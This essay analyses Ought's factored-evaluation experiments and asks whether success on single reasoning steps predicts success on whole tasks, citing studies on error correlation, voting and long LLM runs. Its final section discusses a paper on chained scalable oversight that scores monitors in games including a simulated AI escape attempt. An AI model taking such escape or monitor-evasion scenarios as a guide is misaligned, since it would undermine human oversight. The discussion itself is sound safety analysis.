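
If each trial takes two months, the team will have finished one and be halfway through the second when the three months are up. It will know how its original design performs, but not yet how any change affects it. By contrast, Ought held six Mosaic sessions with time limits and then ran the seventh without them. Six trials at two months each would have taken a year.

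A team can make up for slow trials by running several at once, and in 2019 Ought had enough participants to do so. Parallel trials work well for comparing designs the team already has. They are less useful when the team needs one result before it can think of the next design, as Ought did in the music-review game, where nobody yet knew which questions a judge should ask.

Ought kept to a weekly cycle by limiting each session to an hour, but this left most of the questions unsolved. A team that shortens its trials has to choose a question that a short trial can answer.

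Building software can speed up or slow down iteration. For example, a team that runs one trial by hand every two weeks can complete six in 13 weeks. If it first spends four weeks building a tool that halves the time per trial, it can complete nine. But if it then spends another four weeks rebuilding the tool for a different type of experiment, it can complete only five. The tool saves time only if the design stays the same for long enough. Ought changed from generation to evaluation about four months after the first reading sessions on Mosaic, so it had good reason to be wary of building software for one design.

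### Which tools a first result needed

A group running its first relay needs a puzzle, a shared document, a code editor and a clock. Goldhaber's app became useful when dozens of strangers were choosing among 40 puzzles at different times, because an organiser would otherwise have had to arrange every handover.

A first tree could have been almost as simple. An organiser gives one person the root question, sends that person's subquestions to four others, and returns the answers. If each participant sees only the messages addressed to them, they are properly isolated. The organiser can then compare the result with that of someone working through a similar tree alone. This is close to the experiment that Ought proposed in July 2018, and it would have given an early estimate of how much isolation worsens the answers. It would not have shown what happens in deep trees. Ought's difficulties with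 manual scheduling are good evidence that a larger group working quickly on several layers needs an automated scheduler, even for its first result.

Most of Mosaic's other features made it easier to apply the same rules every time. Without Mosaic, a person who had read the whole text could act as the oracle and answer by message, and a word processor could count characters. But enforcing such rules by hand would have been a large job at the scale of the 2019 games.

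Neither Patchwork nor Affable was necessary for a first result with human participants. Automation matters if a tree needs more work than people can supply, or if the aim is to replace the people with machines. Ought had both in mind for the long term, but by October 2019 it had completed only parts of its planned work on this software and had gone ahead with the human trials anyway.

Mosaic2 was designed for running many experiments of different types. Experimenters would specify how participants should interact, and could then run generation, evaluation or debate without writing a separate app for each. This was a sensible response to having built Mosaic around one type of experiment, but it came late. Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, about two months after announcing that Mosaic2 was coming.

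## What did testing single steps and shallow trees show?

In October 2019, Ought handed the design of strategies to its staff, partly because it could not tell from unfinished trees whether a strategy worked. The staff were to look for strategies that should consistently pick the right answer and also work outside reading comprehension. They would test single-layer trees first and check that each stage worked before building on it. Ought also recruited ten academics to a board that would review its experiments.

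Ought published the first result, from the film-review experiment, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in January 2020. Judges who each saw a single step of an argument could tell some true claims from false ones. But the success rate depended heavily on how Ought combined their judgments, and splitting an argument among several judges was not clearly better than showing one judge a few quotations.

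### How the film-review experiment worked

For each trial, an expert read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. Ought later scored the judges against these ratings, which it treated as the correct answers.

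The expert then built a claim tree supporting the claim, even if it was false. Another expert, who had also read the review, rebutted each step with further quotations, chosen to show that the evidence did not support the claim or that a supporting quotation was misleading out of context. The second expert did this for true claims as well as false ones.

Each claim came in the three versions described earlier: alone (depth 0), with quotations (depth 1), and with subclaims between the claim and the quotations (depth 2). Depth-1 judges saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals. At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, while others saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Every judge gave a credence (a probability from 0 to 100 per cent) and explained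 it in writing.

Only the depth-2 version divides an argument. A depth-1 tree has one step, so each judge sees the whole argument but not the whole review.

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps.

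### From credences to a verdict

Several judges assessed each step, and Ought combined their credences by taking a chosen percentile, a form of ensembling. For example, the 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent is 17.5 per cent, which is three-quarters of the way from the lowest credence to the next. If the result was above a chosen threshold, Ought counted the step as valid. It then applied the weakest-link rule, accepting the root claim as true only if every step was valid.

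One of Ought's trees shows how the two rules work together. Its root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The expert gave four subclaims: the reviewer emphasised the film's political reading of Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The root claim was false because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics.

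This tree has five steps, one for each subclaim and one from the subclaims to the root. The credences below are invented to show the calculation.

| Step | Credences of four judges (%) | 25th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations to subclaim on Chinese history | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | 60.3 |
| Quotations to subclaim on Communism | 55, 75, 80, 95 | 70.0 | 55.6 |
| Quotations to subclaim on the film's reception | 70, 70, 85, 90 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
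| Quotations to subclaim on the reviewer's excitement | 65, 85, 90, 95 | 80.0 | 65.6 |
| Subclaims to root claim | 20, 70, 75, 80 | 57.5 | 21.5 |

In this example, one judge has noticed that the subclaims leave out what the reviewer was glad about. If Ought uses the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, all five steps pass and it wrongly accepts the claim. If it uses the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent, the last step fails and it correctly rejects the claim. With only a few judges, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest credence, so one sceptical judge can veto the whole argument.

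A low percentile had an advantage in this experiment because the judges were too trusting. On most steps their average credence was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false, so averaging would have let through more false claims, which Ought particularly wanted to avoid.

But a low percentile also makes a step's result depend on how many people judged it, since the lowest of twelve credences is usually lower than the lowest of four. Ought did not fix the number of judges per step, so some steps were more likely to fail because more people had judged them.

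### How accurate were the verdicts?

At depth 0, the median credence was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When participants had to guess whether a claim was true, they were right on 20 of the 51 trees, which is consistent with chance, so judges could not recognise the true claims from their wording or from general knowledge. If they did better at greater depths, the evidence in the trees must have helped.

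The next table gives Ought's main results. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that Ought accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
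| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, so they seem to include the two trees that Ought otherwise left out.

At depth 2, the process was cautious. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Overall, 34 of the 49 verdicts (69 per cent) were correct. The standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 49), or about 0.066, which gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 56 to 82 per cent. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51 per cent of the time.

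Even this wide interval is too favourable, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, it searched for the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 per cent, then reported the scores on the same trees. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from settings that happened to suit these judgments.

The depth-0 results illustrate the danger. Those judges had no evidence, yet the search found settings with perfect precision. At those settings, Ought accepted only two claims, both of them true. Two claims picked at random from the 51 would both be true nearly a quarter of the time.

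Other settings give noticeably worse results at depth 2. Ought reported the rates for the last three rows below, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
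| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The results barely change if the threshold rises from 23 to 29 per cent. But using the median and a threshold of 75 per cent would also have been a reasonable choice beforehand, and with it Ought would have got only two more verdicts right than by rejecting everything. Ought acknowledged that few settings gave both high precision and high accuracy. It had chosen a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but thought the set-up had since changed too much for the comparison to be helpful.

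The choice of settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed. On many steps, their credences for the same claim and evidence ranged very widely, so using a different percentile could easily turn a pass into a fail. Judges did agree that some true claims were obviously true, but they never agreed as strongly that a claim was false.

There is still some evidence of a real signal. Ought found the weakest step in each depth-2 tree, using the 25th percentile of the credences. That step scored below 25 per cent in 9 of the 25 trees with false root claims, but in only 1 of the 24 trees with true ones. If judges could not tell the two groups apart, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a hundred experiments. This was also an exploratory finding, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Judges also missed the bad step in most arguments for false claims. Rejecting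 only the trees whose weakest step scored below 25 per cent would have let through 16 of the 25 false claims.

### Did the extra layer help?

Ought hoped accuracy would rise with depth, because otherwise building larger trees would have little point. Accuracy was 65 per cent at depth 1 and 69 per cent at depth 2, but a gap this small is almost no evidence of which is better. Assuming the two sets of verdicts are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 14 percentage points in favour of depth 1 to 23 in favour of depth 2.

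Researchers would need a much larger experiment to rank the two depths. If they used separate claims at each depth, they would need roughly 1,400 per depth to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 65 and 70 per cent. If they used the same claims at both depths, as Ought did, they would need fewer, but still well over 100.

The comparison also favoured depth 2 in two ways. Ought told the experts to write claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Judges assessing the root claim at depth 2 could also see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges got 200 of each. Some of the extra text was standard wording that added no information, so the real difference was smaller. Ought noted that depth 2 did not do much better even with the additional text.

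A depth-1 judge already sees the whole argument, so most of the evidence that judges can recognise good arguments is not evidence that dividing the work helps. Ought could have measured the effect of isolation directly by showing some judges an entire depth-2 tree and comparing their verdicts with those of the step-by-step judges. In debate, a related proposal for supervising AI systems, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

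### Finding the cause of each error

The small trees made errors much easier to investigate. In the music-review game, a wrong verdict might have come from a bad question, a misread quotation or a clever lie many layers down. In the film-review experiment, Ought could see which step passed or failed, reread the few hundred characters the judges had seen, and check their written explanations.

For this analysis, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It found 9 trees in which it had accepted a false claim and 12 in which it had rejected a true one. The precision it reported for the same settings implies 8 false claims accepted, not 9. Many of the trees had more than one cause of error.

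| Cause | Trees affected |
|---|---|
| **False claim accepted** | **9 in total** |
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 |
| A single step was too complex | 8 |
| Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| Root claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| Rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |
| **True claim rejected** | **12 in total** |
| Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| Truth of the root claim was unclear | 5 |
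| Tree did not provide clear enough evidence | 3 |
| Claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
| Subclaims were too specific | 3 |

The tree about the banned film has the two most common problems. Its last step was supposed to be a small, easy judgment, but judges had to notice that being glad about a film's release is different from being glad about its political message. The rebutting expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no line of the review states that the evidence is missing. Ought suggested letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals and support them with quotations.

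Short quotations could also mislead when the rest of the review made their meaning clear. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Ought described the general pattern in terms of probabilities. If S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

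P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Someone who sees only the quotation should think the claim more likely true than not, while someone who has read the review should think it very unlikely. In some cases a 300-character quotation would have corrected the impression, so Ought could have fixed the problem by raising its 200-character limit. In others, the relevant details, such as one of the activists being a college graduate, were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and it was hard to fit enough of them into a short quotation. A longer limit would not fully solve this, because someone still has to gather the details into an argument.

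True claims posed a similar difficulty. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. No short quotation captures the effect of the whole passage, so judges see weak evidence for the true claim that the film is avant-garde. Ought called this a fundamental limitation of factored evaluation with *small* trees and expected larger trees to help, but its experiment did not test this.

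Other errors had little to do with the method. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 cases in which judges rejected true claims. Ought also decided that some root claims were less clearly true or false than the experts had thought, so some of the judges' apparent errors may not have been errors. It proposed having several people review each claim before anyone built a tree for it.

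These diagnoses are more useful than a score alone because each suggests a specific design change. But Ought assigned the causes after seeing the results and had not tried any of the remedies, so it could not be confident they would work.

### What the experiment left out

Experts wrote the subclaims and picked the quotations, so the results cannot show whether people with little context could have found the right questions. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Each wrote the claim and its tree together, so they could choose claims that were easy to argue in a few short steps. Ought said the results might not carry over to claims that require more complex inferences.

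Having the same experts argue for both true and false claims could also have biased the results. If the experts were worse at defending false claims, the judges may have rejected some of those claims because the arguments were clumsy. A more skilful liar might then have fooled the judges more often. Ought recommended that future experimenters check for this bias.

Isolation was also imperfect because there were few participants, and many judged more than one step of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid assigning people to the same tree twice, asked them whether earlier work had given them extra context, and excluded their judgments if it had. It also made sure no participant saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree.

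The trees stopped at depth 2, and the largest had only five steps. Ought eventually wanted to evaluate claims about whole collections of books, and expected a depth-5 tree to reliably settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree. But each added step gives judges another chance to make a mistake, and the trees were too shallow to show whether the benefits of more depth would outweigh that risk.

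### The end of the human experiments

In the January 2020 report, Ought proposed fixing more of the analysis in advance, sampling claims independently of the trees, giving judges the same amount of text at every depth, and looking for a clear advantage from deeper trees. It also suggested starting with a simpler task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic, to find out whether unclear instructions had caused some of the disagreement.

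There is no public sign that Ought ran these follow-ups. In a forum post later that year, Ought (2020) wrote that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, shortly before it published the proposals, and had since built Elicit, then a tool for making and recording forecasts. The reports listed in Ought's *Updates* include no later experiment on factored evaluation with human participants. In a 2020 funding announcement, Ought described its current work as small in scale and "mostly with human experts", but it did not mention any new trials of this kind.

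Ought has not published its reasons for ending the experiments. *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes factored cognition and factored evaluation as "yet unproven" and argues that human work is too expensive to make good reasoning abundant. But Ought made these points to explain why it wanted to automate forecasting, not why it ended the experiments.

The founders discussed the change of direction in a later Latent Space podcast interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. Jungwon Byun, who had joined Ought as chief operating officer in 2019, said that a product affects people's lives more directly than published research, which someone else has to put into practice. Andreas Stuhlmüller said that if suitable models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments with models instead of people. Both comments help to explain what Ought did next, but neither founder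 said why the human trials stopped when they did.

Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) is a short post linking to the January results. The researcher Wei Dai later asked under the post whether this had been the final update and what had happened. The results did not seem very conclusive to him. At a public question session in August 2022, someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside Elicit. Ought's staff replied that they were not sure, and named a few researchers at other organisations who were interested in it.

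## Does success on the parts predict success on the whole?

Ought's plan to check each stage before building on it saves time only if good results on the stages carry over to whole tasks. A simple formula predicts how well the whole should do, and researchers have since tested such predictions by running complete processes with language models. In one case the prediction held for more than a million steps. In others, the whole did much better or much worse than results on the parts suggested.

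### The simplest prediction

Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of them necessary, and a worker gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happens at the others. The probability of getting the whole task right is then *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps and *p* = 0.95, this is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Workers who get one step in twenty wrong therefore fail at the whole task almost two times in three. To succeed 90 per cent of the time, they would need to be 99.5 per cent accurate on each step.

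Ensembling improves the odds considerably. If three workers do every step and pass on the majority answer, a step is right when at least two of them are right:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.857375 + 0.135375 = 0.99275

The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.99275²⁰, or about 86 per cent. The group could instead do the same amount of work by running the whole task three times and voting only on the final answer, but at least two of the three runs would be right only 29 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single run. Small steps help partly because the group can catch an error before anyone builds on it.

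A small error in measuring *p* can change the prediction a lot. If a worker gets 95 of 100 test steps right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 88.8 to 97.9 per cent. Over 20 steps, the predicted success rate is 9 per cent at the low end of that interval and 65 per cent at the high end.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, difficulty is fixed, and the decomposition is correct. Whether errors are independent can greatly affect the overall success rate. In each row below, workers get each of the 20 steps right on 95 per cent of tasks.

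| Where the errors fall | Whole tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| All 20 steps fail on the same 5% of tasks | 95% |
| Errors are independent | 36% |
| Each step fails on a different 5% of tasks | 0% |

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that work out value-added tax, uses the product of the step accuracies only as a reference point, because accuracy on whole cases can differ from it. Whole-case accuracy can be higher if errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower if errors are spread out or arise when one worker hands over to another.

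Average accuracy per step can be misleading if difficulty varies. An average of 95 per cent could come from 19 steps that never fail and one that always does, in which case the whole task always fails. Or the steps might be 99 per cent reliable in half of the tasks and 91 per cent reliable in the other half. The average is still 95 per cent, but workers would complete 48 per cent of whole tasks, compared with 36 per cent if every step were 95 per cent reliable.

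If only 60 per cent of tasks are decomposed into steps that lead to the right answer, the success rate can't normally exceed 60 per cent, however accurately the steps are carried out. With majority voting at each of the 20 steps, it would be about 52 per cent.

### The cost of requiring every step to pass

The same multiplication applies to judging. Suppose an argument has four sound steps and judges accept each one 90 per cent of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, they accept the whole argument with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so they reject about a third of such arguments.

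The rule is much better at stopping bad arguments. If one of the four steps is unsound and judges let it through 10 per cent of the time, the whole argument passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7 per cent. This may be a good trade-off if accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one, but it gets worse as arguments get longer. Judges with the same accuracy would accept only 35 per cent of sound ten-step arguments. In the film-review experiment, Ought accepted 10 of 24 true claims with trees averaging 4.2 steps, which is about the rate expected if steps were independent and each passed 81 per cent of the time.

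A majority vote of three judges at each step raises the acceptance rate for the sound four-step argument from 66 to 89 per cent, again assuming that the judges err independently.

### When workers make the same mistake

Voting helps in these examples because two workers rarely get the same step wrong. Suppose instead that one step in forty misleads everybody. On the remaining steps workers err independently, just often enough to keep each worker's overall accuracy at 95 per cent. About half of each worker's errors are now shared, and a 20-step task succeeds at these rates:

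| Workers voting on each step | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 58% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% |

Adding voters doesn't remove the misleading steps, so the success rate never exceeds 0.975²⁰, or about 60 per cent. A component test that gives each step to one worker can't reveal the difference between the two columns, because workers are 95 per cent accurate in both. The experimenter has to give the same step to several workers and count how often they are wrong together.

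*Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of AI models that interpret images, uses a standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), to calculate how many independent voters a group is equivalent to. Here *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example above, ρ is about 0.49, so by this measure even an unlimited number of voters is equivalent to only about two independent ones.

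Voting can even raise the error rate. Suppose three workers answer 40 questions, three of which are tricky. Workers A and B miss the first tricky question, B and C miss the second, and A and C miss the third. Each worker misses two of the 40 questions, or 5 per cent, but the majority misses three, or 7.5 per cent. If a 20-step task draws its steps at random from such questions, voting lowers its success rate from 36 to 21 per cent. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members.

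*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote could not identify which. The vote may still have beaten a typical model, so someone who doesn't know which model is best might reasonably prefer it.

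Repeated attempts by one model can be more independent than this suggests. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which voting over several attempts raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. A gain that large is possible only if the attempts often go wrong in different ways. Researchers therefore have to measure how often errors coincide on their particular task.

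### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used measurements of single steps to plan a very long run, then carried it out. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move used a separate call to a language model, which received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position for the next call.

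They first measured error rates on a random sample of moves. Because the strategy was fixed, they could work out the correct position and reply for any move without playing the ones before it. The error rates stayed about the same as they added disks, which they needed in order to extrapolate to a bigger puzzle. They also ran the model they eventually chose, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times.

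They used these error rates to set the voting rule. Rather than take a fixed number of votes, the system kept sampling replies to a step until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right reply has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the right reply wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

A task of *s* steps then succeeds with probability (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ. Meyerson and colleagues wanted a 95 per cent chance of a run without errors, which required a margin of at least three votes. The table shows why a margin of one or two is too small, assuming an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what they saw in replies of normal length.

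| Required lead | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | Effectively zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The system also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words), because these were more likely to be wrong.

The full run got every move right. One perfect run is weak evidence for the predicted success rate of 95 per cent, because a process that works half the time could easily produce one too. The voting record, which covers over a million steps, is stronger evidence. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the model of independent errors predicted.

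The run also revealed shared mistakes that the sample had missed. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. When Meyerson and colleagues counted the overlong replies and repaired the badly formatted ones instead of discarding them, the number was much higher. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies they published, the model had misread which disk was at the top of a peg, and it made the same illegal move each time. A sample of 10,000 moves has about a one per cent chance of including any particular move, so sampling is a poor way to find a rare step that most workers get wrong. If most replies to move 10,241 had been wrong in the same way, voting would probably have selected the wrong move and spoiled the whole run.

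Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition in advance. In the prompt, they instructed the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had left it alone, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They did this to test whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could think of one. The result is good evidence that small, isolated steps can add up to a very long piece of work, but it doesn't show that anyone can find such steps for a task that nobody knows how to divide.

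In a preliminary experiment, models also did the dividing. Some calls split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and proposed a way to combine the results, while others voted on the proposals. With a large enough voting margin, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This is a small step towards testing decomposition, since there are already well-known ways to divide up long multiplication.

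### When earlier mistakes lower later accuracy

Each call in the Hanoi run saw only the current position and the previous move. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied what happens when one model does all the steps and can see its earlier answers. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. As in the Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge.

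If a model's accuracy per step were a constant *p*, the number of steps it could complete with probability *s* would be ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step would complete 69 steps half of the time. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model in the main test had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Constant accuracy would have to be below about 95.5 per cent to give that result, so first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to how many turns the models would stay correct.

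Sinha and colleagues scored whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline in accuracy from turn to turn therefore can't come from an early mistake making every later total wrong.

To find the cause, they edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which they attributed to the length of the text. This drop mostly disappeared in the largest models, which have over 200 billion parameters. But even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. So a model's earlier errors lower its later accuracy, at least when it answers without reasoning first.

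Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also found that other models stayed accurate for longer if they could see only the most recent turns. This supports isolating workers, because past mistakes cannot make a worker more error-prone if the worker never sees them. But isolation does not protect workers from a wrong answer that they have to use. In the running-sum task, hiding the history does not correct an error in the current total.

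Voting helped much less here than in the Hanoi run. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote on every turn with a 12-billion-parameter model, the model lasted only slightly longer. One possible reason is that the replies were less independent. The model produced each one immediately, without reasoning, and from the same history. In the Hanoi run, the model reasoned through each move from a fresh prompt. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but they show that a gain from voting in one process may not carry over to another.

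### What gets lost between the steps

In 2022 Press and colleagues named the "compositionality gap", the share of cases in which a model answers two linked questions correctly on their own but gets the combined question wrong. They tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that the gap persists in newer models, including versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park. These models had to make the connection in a single answer, whereas a worker in a decomposition tree would receive the name of the country in writing. The gap is therefore more a reason to write down intermediate answers than an objection to factored cognition.

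Writing answers down creates a problem because the next worker sees only what the previous one chose to write. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by dividing mathematics problems into stages and comparing two versions of the process. In the first, each stage received only the output of the stage before it. In the second, it also received the original problem. With four stages, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0 per cent of the problems in the first version and 55.5 per cent in the second. It solved 79.5 per cent in a single call.

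Much of the loss came from a hand-off that omitted how the quantities in the problem were related. The first stage was supposed to list the quantities and what the problem asked for, so a model could follow the instruction perfectly and still leave out the relationships. In a three-stage version of the process, Bu and colleagues told the model to keep "every relationship stated" between the quantities, and the loss from isolation for gemma-3-12B fell from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0. A component test that scored the list against the original instruction would have missed the omission.

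Bu and colleagues also tried to predict which stage would lose accuracy from the type of hand-off and the type of work the next stage did. They recorded their predictions before running two new processes. Their rule disagreed with a simpler one on four predictions. It was wrong about three, and the fourth test was invalid. They concluded that researchers have to find the losses by measuring one stage at a time within the running process. Their models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and the problems were short enough to fit in a single call. With problems that short, an easy remedy is to give every stage the original problem, but this won't work for material too long for any worker to read.

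In other recent comparisons, performance also dropped when the parts were combined. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents mostly passed the registration and keypoint tracking stages when they did each one separately, but passed them less often as part of the full analysis. Each combination of agent and task had only three trials. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) contains a more extreme case. Gemini Flash 3 completed a data analysis every time when it received all the instructions together, and never when it received them one step at a time. It mishandled a file path at the second step in every attempt, so a vote among several attempts would not have helped.

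The whole can also do better than the parts suggest. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that involve sending requests to online services. The models passed 93 per cent of single subtasks and 74 per cent of chains of 20, excluding a small group of chains that no model ever passed. Success on the 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the success rates on the individual subtasks. One likely reason is that not all 20 subtasks were necessary, so *n* in the formula was too large. The grader checked only the final result and the earlier results that later work relied on, and a typical successful run made 14 requests.

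Workers may also be able to repair a fault once they see the whole process run. In *Imaging-101* (2026), coding agents wrote programs for scientific imaging. When an agent had a sound plan but its individual functions failed their tests, it still produced a working program in 8 of 22 cases, because it could use error messages from the complete program to correct the code. When both the plan and the functions were sound, failures came from fitting the pieces together. For example, different files might expect data in different shapes, which a test of one function cannot reveal.

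The probability that every step is right always equals the probability that the first is right, times the probability that the second is right *given that the first was*, and so on to the end. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tracks the share of office workflows in which every subtask so far has succeeded, which gives these conditional probabilities. In one set of workflows, that share fell from 61.4 per cent after the first subtask to 30.1 per cent after the second, so an agent that had succeeded at the first had about a 49 per cent chance of succeeding at the second. A component test can estimate this probability only if its input resembles what a successful earlier step would pass on.

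### A chain of oversight that nobody ran

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of AI supervisors in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so the paper multiplies the chances of success at each step to estimate the chance that the whole chain works.

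They estimated those chances from four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it: the party game Mafia, a debate in front of a judge, a search for hidden faults in code, and a simulated escape attempt by an AI system. They gave each model ratings using Elo, a system from chess that converts a difference in rating into a chance of winning. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, and used those lines to calculate the chance of winning each step.

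A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and overseers have a 300-point advantage over opponents of equal ability. If the first overseer faces the final model directly, it is at a 100-point disadvantage and wins 36 per cent of the time. If a model halfway between them serves as an intermediate step, each overseer has a 100-point advantage and wins 64 per cent of the time. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.64², or about 41 per cent. With four steps, each is easier still, but the chance that all succeed drops to 33 per cent.

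Using the lines from their games and the best number of steps for each, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight across a 400-point gap:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random would be right in half of single debates, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks.

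Engels and colleagues acknowledged that they had simulated only single steps of oversight, not the whole chain, and that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors more or less damaging. In the example with two steps, the 41 per cent success rate could be anywhere from 28 to 64 per cent, depending on how often the failures coincide. Winning a game is also different from completing a step. An overseer that identifies the villain in Mafia has not made the opposing model trustworthy, but the next step in the chain depends on that model being trustworthy. To test whether a step works, someone would have to use the first overseer to produce the second and then see how well the second does its job, since better estimates of the win rates would not show this.

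### When only a joint trial will do

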